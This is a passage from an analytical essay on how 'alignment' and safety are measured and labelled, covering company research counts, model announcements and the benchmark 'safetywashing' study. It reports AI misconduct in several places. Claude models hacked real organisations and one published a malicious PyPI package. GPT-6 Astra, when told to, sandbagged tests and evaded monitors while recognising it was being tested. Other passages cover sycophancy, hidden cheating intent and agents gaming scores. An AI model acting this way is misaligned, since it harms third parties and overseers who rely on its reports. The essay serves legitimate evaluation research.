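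Citation totals are even more sensitive to single papers. The data omit the InstructGPT paper, which had only OpenAI authors and about 13,000 citations, but include OpenAI's blog post about the same work, listed with no citations. OpenAI's generative AI research in the data has 17,709 citations in total. Adding the missing paper would raise that by 73%, and nearly all of the increase would be counted under post-training.

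*We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), the AI Disclosures Project's summary of its study for general readers, overstates the study's result. It claims that 96% of corporate "safety" outputs stop at concerns that arise before release, such as alignment and benchmarking. But the percentage is a share of all 1,527 company papers in the study, whatever their subject. Of these, 67 (4%) mention topics such as medicine, misinformation or copyright, and most of the other 96% are not about safety.

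A better estimate uses the paper's figures for the share of papers on each topic that were also about safety. If these shares hold for companies, about 32 of the 255 company safety papers (12%) dealt with the neglected topics. That still supports the complaint that companies study deployed products too little, but the gap is smaller than in the summary. The mistake came from the wrong denominator and would have happened under any definition of "alignment".

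The journal version, *Real-world gaps in AI governance research* (2026), uses the same 1,178 items but describes them as papers on "AI risk and reliability" instead of safety and reliability.

### Trends from titles alone

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) compared the companies over time, using 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic blog posts and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index. A Gemini model read each title and gave the probabilities that it was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke then rounded the safety probability to zero or one, which discards a good deal of information. If ten titles each had a 40% chance of being about safety, about four of them should be, but the count would record none.

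The estimated safety share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell at Anthropic. Finke concluded that someone judging OpenAI and Anthropic only on recent output might rank them equally, although the margins of error overlapped or nearly did. Finke also warned that a blog post on a company's front page and a paper in an index are very different units.

Commenters on the forum version of *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* found larger problems. Anthropic publishes many safety posts only on a separate alignment site, which Finke's program had not covered. If Anthropic had gradually moved such posts there, the share of safety posts on its main site would have fallen even if its research had not changed.

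Another commenter objected that companies publish very little of the research that improves their best language models. Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of scientific work, which lowers its apparent safety share. Suppose a company produces 100 pieces of research on language models, 20 of them about safety. If it publishes 16 of the safety pieces and 8 of the others, its safety share appears to be 67% instead of 20%. If it also has a science division that publishes 40 papers, its apparent share falls to 25%, although its safety work is the same.

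Finke thought successful capabilities research would still appear after a delay of about six months. The commenter replied that companies rarely release it, so only private data could answer the question. A third commenter dismissed the comparison, saying that no company was working on safety in a way that could prevent extinction. By that definition, every company's safety share would be zero even with better data.

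Of the three studies, Finke's depends most on the word "alignment" itself. A model given only the title "Aligning language models to follow instructions" has little besides that word to indicate whether the work is about safety. Delaney and colleagues read abstracts, and sometimes whole papers, so they could also use each paper's stated purpose.

### Preference, deception and risk

Alibaba, which releases models that anyone can download, uses "alignment" for a product goal. Its *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists "preference alignment" among the aims of a late stage of training and describes it as making answers more helpful, more engaging and better in style. In its 2025 paper on the reasoning model R1, DeepSeek, another Chinese developer of downloadable models, similarly described a second stage of reinforcement learning as aligning the model with human preferences to make it more helpful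 and harmless.

Both companies use "alignment" in the sense that Jha and colleagues call "Alignment as Fine-Tuning", in which a model is aligned if its observable behaviour is what users or developers want. Alibaba's definition is the most commercial of these, but it isn't safety-washing, because it doesn't describe engagement or style as safety measures.

Judging models by user preference can also reward bad behaviour. In spring 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, and users complained that it agreed with whatever they said. According to the AI Disclosures Project, OpenAI had relied on favourable results from A/B tests on users and set aside its expert testers' misgivings. OpenAI later admitted that it had no deployment evaluations tracking sycophancy. If "alignment" meant only that users liked the replies, the update would have counted as progress.

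The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out when the company's models need extra safeguards, discuss "deceptive alignment", the risk that a model deliberately undermines human control. Anthropic also uses "alignment" mainly for dangerous tendencies. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for the model Claude Mythos Preview covers possible sources of misalignment, and whether the model can keep secrets or reason in ways that people cannot follow. The model's system card, a report on its abilities and safety, separates the alignment assessment from the tests of cybersecurity skills.

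Even within this sense, a model can be better aligned and more dangerous. *Section 4a*, a summary of part of that card, quotes Anthropic as calling Mythos Preview its "best-aligned" model to date by a significant margin, but also as saying that it "likely poses the greatest alignment-related risk". The model acts badly less often, but can do more damage when it does. If $N$ is the number of tasks, $p$ the chance of a misaligned action in each and $d$ the average damage from one, the expected damage is

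$$D = N \, p \, d$$

In a hypothetical example, an older model takes 10 misaligned actions per million tasks, each causing $1,000 of damage, while a newer model takes 2, each causing $20,000. Expected damage per million tasks rises from $10,000 to $40,000, and total damage rises further if people trust the newer model with more tasks. A developer who reports only the lower rate of misaligned actions would be accurate about alignment but would omit the increase in risk.

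### OpenAI's "most aligned model"

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of a new model, calls it the world's "most intelligent and aligned model". The announcement has a table of results under the heading "Alignment", which includes these comparisons with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned outcomes when using a computer | 22.0% | 2.4% |
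| The same, with automatic review of the model's actions | 4.3% | 1.8% |
| Attempts to get round a control | 0.29% | 0.00% |
| Going beyond the authorised target in a hacking exercise | 48.2% | 0.0% |
| Misleading claims, mainly about its own abilities | 12.2% | 4.2% |

Most of these tests measure restraint, and none measures whether people like the model's replies, which was the main evidence for InstructGPT in 2022. But OpenAI also explains the claim by citing "substantial improvements in understanding user intent", which Christiano would count as a gain in capability, and tells customers they can delegate tasks with greater confidence.

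The evidence for "the world's most aligned" is weak. OpenAI gives scores for another company's models on only one of these tests, which measures computer use without automatic review. Three of Anthropic's models scored between 9.5% and 18.3% there, and the table has no score for Google's. The results support a narrower claim, that Astra had the fewest misaligned outcomes of five models on a test OpenAI designed.

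A score of zero failures also needs careful interpretation. If a model fails with probability $p$ on each of $n$ independent runs, the chance of no failures is $(1-p)^n$. A model that fails 1% of the time would have no failures in 300 runs about 5% of the time, so 300 clean runs would be fairly good evidence that the failure rate on such runs is below 1%. They would not be evidence about situations where the model behaves differently, including those it does not recognise as tests.

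According to Transformer, the testing organisation Apollo Research found that OpenAI's Astra was often aware of being tested. Apollo said Astra's low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment". The tests therefore leave open whether Astra is well aligned.

On the day of the launch, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was better aligned than Sol but harder to monitor. When researchers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught, and could sometimes get sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors. Astra did as the researchers asked, so this was a success in the instruction-following sense of alignment, but it is a bad sign for takeover avoidance because a model with a hidden aim could use the same skill.

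The loss of monitorability also makes another of OpenAI's results harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misalignment as Sol. Fewer flags are good evidence of better behaviour only if the monitor works equally well on both models. If each model misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught 80 of Sol's cases but only 40 of Astra's, the flags would halve although the behaviour was equally bad. There is no sign that this happened, and OpenAI saw the evasion mostly when it had asked for it.

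Six days after the launch, OpenAI added some of these limits to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It clarified which tests it had built after training and wrote that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

These documents are better evidence of overstatement than of safety-washing. The phrase about understanding users presents a gain in capability as alignment, but the main results are about whether the model stays within its limits. OpenAI also published the evidence against its own headline on the same day.

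### When Anthropic changed its classification

In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) corrected the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two configurations of one model. It changed the "alignment risk" in the summary from low to "very low" to match a later part of the card. Anthropic rated Mythos 5 roughly comparable to an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, in behavioural tests. Late in July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 repeated the "very low" rating for Fable 5. The rating covers a range of risk levels, since Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 called that model's risk very low "though higher than for previous Sonnet models".

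Six days after the Opus 5 card, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The models were doing hacking exercises that required them to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional target. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it to them.

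Mythos 5 went furthest. It set up a disposable email address and used it to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public site that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and one leaked credentials that Mythos 5 used to get into a security company's database.

Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. In September 2026, it revised this description in an alignment assessment that also covered a fourth incident. It attributed the behaviour to two forms of misalignment: "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is doing, and recklessness in pursuing a task.

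The revision is based partly on experiments. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript after changing the evidence available to it. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model was more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it behaved much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. They also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same outputs without the earlier context, and these copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real.

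In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. The model attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Under Christiano's distinction, part of this failure was a misunderstanding of the request. Better understanding alone would probably have done less to stop Mythos 5, which carried on as evidence of real harm grew.

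None of this was an attempted takeover. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercises, no coordination between models and no attempt to hide what they had done. The models were trying to complete their assigned task, so they might have scored well on a narrow measure of instruction following. They were still misaligned, because no reasonable operator would have wanted them to attack strangers, even though the instructions did not say which systems were off limits.

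A list of misalignment incidents would have included none of the first three under Anthropic's July description but all three under its September description, although the models' actions were the same. The fourth incident brings the total to four. Counting test runs instead gives seven, because four separate runs of Opus 4.7 attacked the same target.

Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe. In a later simulation of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. One set of monitors that read the model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they classified the environment as simulated based on that reasoning.

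The "very low" rating may still be defensible if it refers to catastrophe, since Anthropic considers these incidents more severe cases of known problems, not a new kind of misalignment. But a customer who took "very low alignment risk" to mean that the model would not attack real companies was mistaken. The reassuring phrase was easy to misread, though it did not pass off usefulness as safety. In September, Anthropic chose the more damaging description of its own models.

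### The EU AI Act and outside grades

The EU AI Act also uses "alignment" in more than one sense. Recital 110, part of the law's explanatory preamble, discusses the risks of the most capable general-purpose models, including unintended problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent". This sense is close to intent alignment and takeover avoidance. An annex lists the technical documentation that developers of such models must keep. Where applicable, they must describe how they adapted the model, "including alignment and fine-tuning", which sounds much more like post-training.

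A developer could therefore answer the annex by describing how it used RLHF to make a chatbot more agreeable. That answer would be relevant but would not show that people could keep control of the model. The EU's 2025 code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, is more precise. It lists misalignment with human intent, misalignment with human values, hallucination and power-seeking as separate tendencies to consider.

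Precise terms don't guarantee demanding tests. Delaney and colleagues noted in 2024 that the Act required safety evaluations but left the details to standards bodies. They expected companies to want to help design the evaluations, partly because companies know technical details that outsiders don't. They also warned that companies might design tests that look rigorous but are easy to pass.

Some outside reviewers grade companies' reporting instead of their models. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google to assess how transparent and verifiable the documents are. A high mark would therefore mean that a company had explained its tests well, not that its model had behaved well.

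Outside experts grade the companies for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which Finke considers much better than counting titles. The December 2025 edition covered eight companies and used 35 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. It had no overall grade for "alignment". A chatbot's harmful answers counted under current harms, and a company's plans for controlling AI more capable than people counted under existential safety.

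Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, the highest overall grade, but no company did better than a D for existential safety. Someone worried about takeover would therefore learn more from the existential safety grade than from the overall one.

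## Whether better scores on safety benchmarks show better safety

A new model may score higher on a safety benchmark because its developer made it safer, or because it is more capable and the benchmark rewards capability. In their 2024 paper *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues concluded that scores on about half of the safety benchmarks they examined were highly correlated with models' general capabilities.

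### How the test works

The researchers collected scores for 26 openly available chat models on 12 general tests of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and common sense. The models ranged from 0.5 to 180 billion parameters and included versions of Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Falcon. After rescaling each test to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, they looked for the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. This is the first principal component, $PC_1$. If $B$ is the table of rescaled scores, with a row for each model, the capability score of model $i$ is

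$$\text{capability}_i = (B \cdot PC_1)_i$$

This single number accounted for 70.8% of the variation among the chat models and 78.3% among 27 base models, which had gone through only the first stage of training.

They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, with higher scores always meaning safer, and compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation. If $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks and $n$ is the number of models, then without ties

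$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

A value of 1 (or 100%) means that the rankings are identical, and −1 means that they are reversed. Here is the method applied to five invented models:

| Model | Knowledge | Maths | Capability score | User preference | Equal treatment | Resisting flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 25 | −1.65 | 30 | 60 | 70 |
| B | 50 | 20 | −1.36 | 45 | 50 | 80 |
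| C | 60 | 40 | 0.00 | 40 | 80 | 60 |
| D | 70 | 50 | 0.93 | 60 | 55 | 65 |
| E | 80 | 65 | 2.08 | 75 | 70 | 40 |

With only two general tests, which agree closely here, the first component weights them equally. Model A's rescaled scores are −1.41 and −0.91, so its capability score, their sum divided by √2, is −1.65. The models rank in the same order on user preference as on capability, except that B and C swap places. The squared differences in rank add up to 2, so the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. The correlation with capability is 0.3 for equal treatment and −0.8 for resisting flattery. If the pattern held, a company that simply trained a more capable model could expect a better score for user preference and a worse one for resisting flattery.

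Ren, Basart and colleagues also correlated the safety scores with the computing power used in training, which they could find or estimate for 21 of the chat models. The results were mostly similar, so the findings do not depend much on the choice of general tests.

### Which benchmarks followed capability

For comparison, scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5%. Pairs of the general tests had an average correlation of 67.5%. The researchers called anything below 40% low.

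| Area | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | MT-Bench (a language model grades conversations) | 78.7% |
| Alignment | Chatbot Arena (users choose between two anonymous models) | 62.1% |
| Moral knowledge | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Scalable oversight | GPQA and QuALITY (hard science questions and long texts) | 77.7% and 88.8% |
| Calibration | Brier score | 95.5% |
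| Calibration | Root-mean-square calibration error | 20.1% |
| Robustness | ANLI and AdvGLUE (misleading or altered text) | 81.5% and 65.5% |
| Robustness | Three sets of jailbreaks | −42.8% to −28.4% |
| Bias | BBQ Ambiguous, CrowS-Pairs and Discrim-Eval | −37.3% to 33.2% |
| Conduct | MACHIAVELLI (harmful and power-seeking choices in text games) | −49.9% |
| Conduct | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Dangerous knowledge | WMDP (biology, chemistry and hacking) | −87.5% to −81.1% |

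The calibration rows show correlations with accuracy on MMLU, one of the general tests, instead of the capability score.

The alignment results support part of the case against the broad word "alignment". Chatbot Arena correlated as closely with the capability score as MATH, one of the 12 tests that make up the score (61.5%). But this close correlation holds only for alignment in the sense of user preference. The two alignment benchmarks have an average correlation of 70% with the capability score. The average would have been 6% if the researchers had also classed sycophancy and MACHIAVELLI as alignment, as many people would.

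The benchmarks not counted in "about half" also differ from one another. Of the 22 results for chat models in the paper's main tables, ten are above 40%, six are between −40% and 40%, and six are below −40%. More capable models did worse in the last group. For WMDP this is almost true by definition, because the score falls when a model correctly answers more questions about dangerous subjects.

The two calibration measures show how capability can get into a safety score. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. If $c$ is its confidence in an answer and $p(c)$ is how often it is right at that confidence, the Brier score, where lower is better, splits into two parts:

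$$\text{Brier} = \mathbb{E}\left[(p(c)-c)^2\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[p(c)\,(1-p(c))\right]$$

Only part of the Brier score measures calibration. Suppose one model is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, while another is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.09. A developer could report the second model's lower score as better calibration, when the model is only right more often.

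The bias benchmark BBQ has a similar problem. Its ambiguous questions test whether a model falls back on a stereotype when the text does not give the answer. In its other questions the text does give the answer, so they largely test reading, and scores on them had a 76.8% correlation with capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues say that Google DeepMind nevertheless reported these scores as a safety measure, which is their most concrete example of safety-washing. Their correlations show where a misleading claim would be easy to make, but cannot show how often companies make one or whether anybody believes it.

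### Slopes, safety training and small samples

The researchers summarised their work in a forum post, adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, and a commenter called nostalgebraist asked what they meant by the "slope" in one of the paper's diagrams. For an ordinary straight-line fit, the slope is

$$b = r\,\frac{s_y}{s_x}$$

where $r$ is the correlation, $s_y$ the spread of the safety scores and $s_x$ the spread of the capability scores. Suppose five increasingly capable models score 50.0, 50.1, 50.2, 50.3 and 50.4 on a safety test. The correlation is perfect, but no company would advertise a gain of 0.4 points. The commenter suggested reporting the spread alongside the correlation, or using only the slope, since a benchmark is useful for safety-washing only if its score rises a lot with capability.

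One of the researchers, adamk, replied that they had focused on correlation to have one standard measure for all the benchmarks, and agreed that the spread was a more natural way to express the point. If capability barely changes a score, a safety method's effect will usually be easy to see, though adamk said not always. The objection is sound, so the correlations alone overstate how many benchmarks a company could exploit.

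A second commenter, shash42, pointed out that newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety work, so the two could rise together without one causing the other. adamk agreed that the correlations were not causal and might not hold for models trained differently. The base models, which had no safety training after pretraining, still showed correlations of 64.2% on MT-Bench and 69.7% on TruthfulQA, so later safety work can't be the whole explanation.

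Chat training, however, seems to have mattered a lot for jailbreaks. For prompts written by people, the correlation between capability and resistance was −79.2% among base models and −31.4% among chat models. More capable base models are better at carrying out harmful requests, and chat training probably weakened the correlation by teaching some models to refuse.

The sample was also small, with only 26 models, and these were not independent because eight were different sizes of Qwen1.5. Even with 26 independent models, a measured correlation of 40% would be compatible with a true one anywhere from about 0% to 70%. The very high and very low figures are fairly secure, but the exact position of a benchmark near the 40% line is uncertain.

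### When capability makes a model safer

A high correlation with capability does not show that a property is unimportant for safety. A medical chatbot that makes fewer mistakes is safer for patients, even if the only reason is that it knows more medicine. Reasoning ability may help too. Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) compared 32 open models in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* and found that the three most resistant to attack were all reasoning models. They attributed this to the models' ability to reason and reflect on their answers.

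adamk and colleagues accept that capability can improve some safety properties. Their argument is about priorities: if a problem will shrink as models improve anyway, safety researchers should work on something else. This is reasonable advice for a researcher choosing a project, provided that the benchmark really measures the problem and the trend continues. They acknowledge that either condition may fail. On TruthfulQA, larger models at first did worse because they repeated more misconceptions, and the trend later reversed.

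The advice also fits some benchmarks better than others. Researchers studying scalable oversight use GPQA's science questions to test whether people can get reliable answers from an AI that knows more than they do. They can keep the AI the same and change only the method of supervision. Better models' higher scores on GPQA are little evidence of whether the supervision works. Ren, Basart and colleagues answer that rules such as keeping the model constant tend to break down once a benchmark becomes popular, and they prefer benchmarks that control for capability by design.

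### Tests on newer models

Some of the same researchers soon built such a benchmark. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates honesty from accuracy by asking a model about the same fact in two ways. A neutral question reveals what the model believes, and a second prompt gives it a reason to say something false, for example in a press statement. If the two answers conflict, the model has lied. If it gives the same wrong answer both times, it is inaccurate but honest.

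Across 27 models, training compute correlated 87.3% with accuracy and −59.9% with honesty. Of ten leading models, Grok 2 lied most often (63.0% of the time) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet least often (26.6%). Dodging the question does not count as lying, so a model that dodged every question would get a perfect honesty score. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) also found that larger open models tended to be more accurate but not consistently more honest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was honest 74% of the time without extended reasoning and 69% with it.

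Other researchers have since used two of the 2024 paper's "safety" benchmarks to measure capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) measured general capability with ratings from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) and found them only weakly related to how readily models took unsafe actions. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) used GPQA together with MMLU for the same purpose. The number of safety benchmarks that measure capability therefore depends on which tests one counts as safety benchmarks.

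Wang and colleagues ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. They found that the correlation between safety scores and capability depended on which safety score they used. In R-Judge, a model reads records of an agent's actions and decides which are unsafe. Models' average accuracy on safe and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with their scores on MMLU, a capability benchmark, but their accuracy on safe records alone had a correlation of only 0.16.

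R-Judge's official score, F1, combines precision and recall. About 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, which gives

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.527 \times 1}{0.527 + 1} \approx 0.69$$

That beat five of the 21 models, although the program cannot tell a safe record from an unsafe one.

An agent can also appear safe because it lacks capability. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails gets credit for being safe. The small model Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score of 18 models, but on R-Judge it recognised only 4% of safe records as safe.

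The study also shows how a small sample can mislead. Among the first seven models, safety on AgentHarm and accuracy on R-Judge's safe records had a correlation of −0.64, which looked like a trade-off, but among 18 models the correlation was 0.02. The correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios was −0.44 among 21 models and −0.16 among 40, though that difference could be due to chance.

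Results from the newest models give little reason to expect more capable models to be automatically safer. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) tests how models apply human rights to people's actual circumstances. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro led on general capability in late 2025 but came ninth for safety on an index of six risk tests, including MASK and MACHIAVELLI. Claude Opus 4.5 came second on capability and first on safety.

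Safety benchmarks also often disagree with one another. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that those labelled with the same capability ranked models in similar orders, while those labelled with the same safety concept did not. The paper says a safety concept may cover several distinct things, so it does not treat this disagreement as a sign of bad design. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, a benchmark for excessive refusal fell at the opposite end of a scale from three that reward refusing harmful requests. A model that refuses more will tend to look safer on those three and worse on the excessive-refusal benchmark.

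Correlations also leave out how much work it takes to make a more capable model safe. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, proposes measuring the effort $B$ needed to bring a particular failure down to a fixed level in a model of size $N$:

$$B(N) = a\,N^{\alpha}$$

If $\alpha$ is below 1, the effort grows more slowly than the model. For resistance to attacks in a family of small text classifiers, $\alpha$ was 0.60, so a model ten times larger needed about four times as much defensive training. In Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, $\alpha$ was −0.05 for correcting false answers and 0.48 for risky attitudes that the models expressed. For sycophancy it was 0.89, but this estimate was too uncertain to classify. Canale also planted a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, and at four of the five sizes it survived general safety training that did not target it. These figures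 depend on the training method and do not cover today's most capable models, but they show why a single answer for "alignment" would be misleading.

Even a benchmark unrelated to capability may be a poor measure of harm in the world. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% tested only risks defined in advance and 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass rates. They suggest multiplying a model's failure rate on each kind of request by how often people make such requests. Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate. Adjusted for how common such requests are, the expected failures are about 11 and 69 per million queries, a sixfold difference, although the refusal rates are less than three percentage points apart.

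### Ten alignment failures in small models

Researchers can train one model to be safer and check that its capabilities have not changed much, instead of comparing different models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents do this for ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks, power-seeking and reward hacking. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and trained open models of roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. They proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour on one processor, saw the score and tried again, repeating this for up to 48 hours.

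Each failure had three to five benchmarks. The score for a benchmark was the share of the gap between the original model and a perfect result that the training closed:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{old score}}{1 - \text{old score}}$$

Raising a benchmark score from 0.4 to 0.7 closes half the gap to 1. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares closed on each benchmark, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. Closing 90%, 60% and 0% of three gaps would therefore give a score of zero, although the ordinary average is 50%.

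For all ten failures, the best-scoring methods beat the untrained model on a separate benchmark that the agents had never seen. Methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and reduced nearly all the failures in Petri, an automated audit. When the agents trained against only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over. A better score on a single safety benchmark may therefore show improvement only on that benchmark.

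The agents' methods also did better than those proposed by 28 safety researchers on the seven failures the researchers addressed. The comparison favoured the agents, which could try about 150 methods and keep the best, while the researchers had up to eight hours to write a proposal and could not revise it after seeing results. The team excluded 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods for cheating, mostly for resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance.

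This is much better evidence of a safety gain than a new model's higher score. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly lowered performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics or instruction following. They did not reject methods that raised capability, so some of the gain could have come from greater capability. But they did not let the agents copy answers from a stronger model, and half an hour of training without such answers probably didn't make the models much more capable.

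The gains were also partial. In a comparison of setups on sycophancy, the full setup closed 23% to 29% of the gap. In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 chose about 2,400 training examples for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Training on them brought that version's audit score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. The audit covered only the same ten failures, so it doesn't show that the two versions were nearly equal in alignment overall.

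Chen and colleagues call their tests "only proxies" for misalignment in real use, and did not check whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks. The gap between test and real use is larger for takeover avoidance, because a small model that learns to turn down an unfair advantage in a test of power-seeking was never capable of seizing control. Some failures may appear only in more capable models or during work that lasts for days, and the agents would then have no benchmark score to improve.

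*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a further danger when AI systems do alignment research whose results people cannot easily check. The research, and the argument that the next model is safe, could look convincing but contain errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. Developers would then be confident that they had aligned the next model when they had not.

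## Proposals to make the terms clear

Some critics of the word "alignment" want to replace it. Others would keep the word but add a qualifier, define it by the kind of research it covers, or require people who count papers and grants to show how they counted. Three papers described earlier can be used to test these proposals. Conneau and colleagues mapped English word vectors onto Italian ones. The InstructGPT paper describes training a language model to follow instructions. A 2025 OpenAI study found that a model penalised for suspicious reasoning can learn to hide its intent to cheat. If the terms were useful, a count of AI safety research would exclude the word-vector paper, and readers could tell how InstructGPT differs from the study of hidden intent.

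### New names

"AI alignment" itself replaced "Friendly AI", MIRI's earlier name for its subject. Someone who took part in the change recalls that the old name made the problem sound as if it were only about giving an AI good values. The group wanted a more neutral term with less content, and Russell and Christiano then gave it meanings of their own.

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, separated "existential safety", which concerns human extinction, from the safety of present systems such as self-driving cars. They also linked the two, arguing that a safety method that carries over to far more powerful systems would help with both, while one that does not could create "a false sense of security".

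In a follow-up post, Critch widened existential safety to cover other outcomes as bad as extinction and argued against treating "alignment" as a synonym for it. Alignment research usually concerns one person and one AI system. Even if every company's AI did what that company wanted, the systems together might still cause a disaster. Even perfect counts of existential safety research and alignment research would therefore differ.

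Critch also gave ten research areas "entirely subjective" scores for how much they help existential safety. Preference learning, the area nearest to InstructGPT, got 1 out of 10, and interpretability got 8. Fairness got 6, partly because Critch thought meeting today's demands for fairness makes AI governance more credible.

The Future of Life Institute has adopted the term "AI existential safety" as a funder. Its *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* (2023) includes research on how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. The rules for its *Technical Postdoctoral Fellowships*, which pay $80,000 a year, also include technical research that could help make the risk extremely low. Under these rules, work such as preventing car collisions, removing racial bias from predictions of reoffending, or making AI more competent in general does not automatically count, but it can qualify as part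 of a coherent plan to reduce existential risk.

These rules exclude the word vectors. The study of hidden intent fits well, because the rules mention AI that deceives its overseers. InstructGPT is harder to classify. It made a model more useful, but Christiano had the kind of plan the rules require when developing RLHF. If two applicants proposed the same experiment and only one had such a plan, only that one would be eligible. This works for a funder, which can ask to see the plan, but not for someone who has only an abstract.

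The name "AI existential safety" has spread further than most replacements. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a chapter in a scholarly book, is subtitled a history of AI existential safety. But the name's meaning shows small signs of blurring. The Future of Life Institute has an "AI Existential Safety Community", whose page features a member's article on AI in education and children's safety online. The institute's *Fellowships* page invites readers to join an "AI Safety Community" instead. People tend to shorten long names, and dropping "existential" from this one brings back the old ambiguity.

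Yudkowsky has promoted the name "AI notkilleveryoneism", which can't be mistaken for work on self-driving cars. He thinks the risk of AI killing everyone and the risk of banks' AI lending unfairly are different and need different names, as Albergotti reported in *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* (2024).

The name "AI notkilleveryoneism" would exclude both the word vectors and InstructGPT. But it commits its users to the prediction that misaligned AI would kill everyone, and one forum participant objected that people should not talk that way unless they are confident it is true. Another complained that few people had adopted the term, which left the movement without a name its members endorsed, so critics kept calling them "doomers". Even MIRI (2023), which Yudkowsky co-founded, published a post about an "AI notkilleveryoneism (alignment)" problem, using the old word to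 explain the new one.

Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Albergotti that AI safety had always covered a broad range of harms and that others were trying to narrow it. This is a reasonable objection to reserving the word "safety" for extinction risk, since someone harmed by a biased system may well consider that a safety issue, but it doesn't apply to inventing a separate word for extinction risk.

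Another forum post proposed "aimability" for getting an AI to do what its developer or user intends, good or bad, and "goalcraft" for choosing goals that lead to the best outcomes. The writer compared using "alignment" for both to treating building car engines and navigation as one subject. In the writer's Twitter polls, people split about evenly between the two meanings.

These words separate intent alignment from value alignment fairly well. But a model that ignores its instructions and a model that secretly cheats are both badly aimed, so InstructGPT and the study of hidden intent would both count as work on aimability. Someone who wants to separate product work from work on takeover most needs to tell those two apart. The proposal also assumes that people can choose an AI's goals separately from working out how to train the AI to have them, which Grietzer disputes. None of the counts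 or grant calls described earlier sorts work this way.

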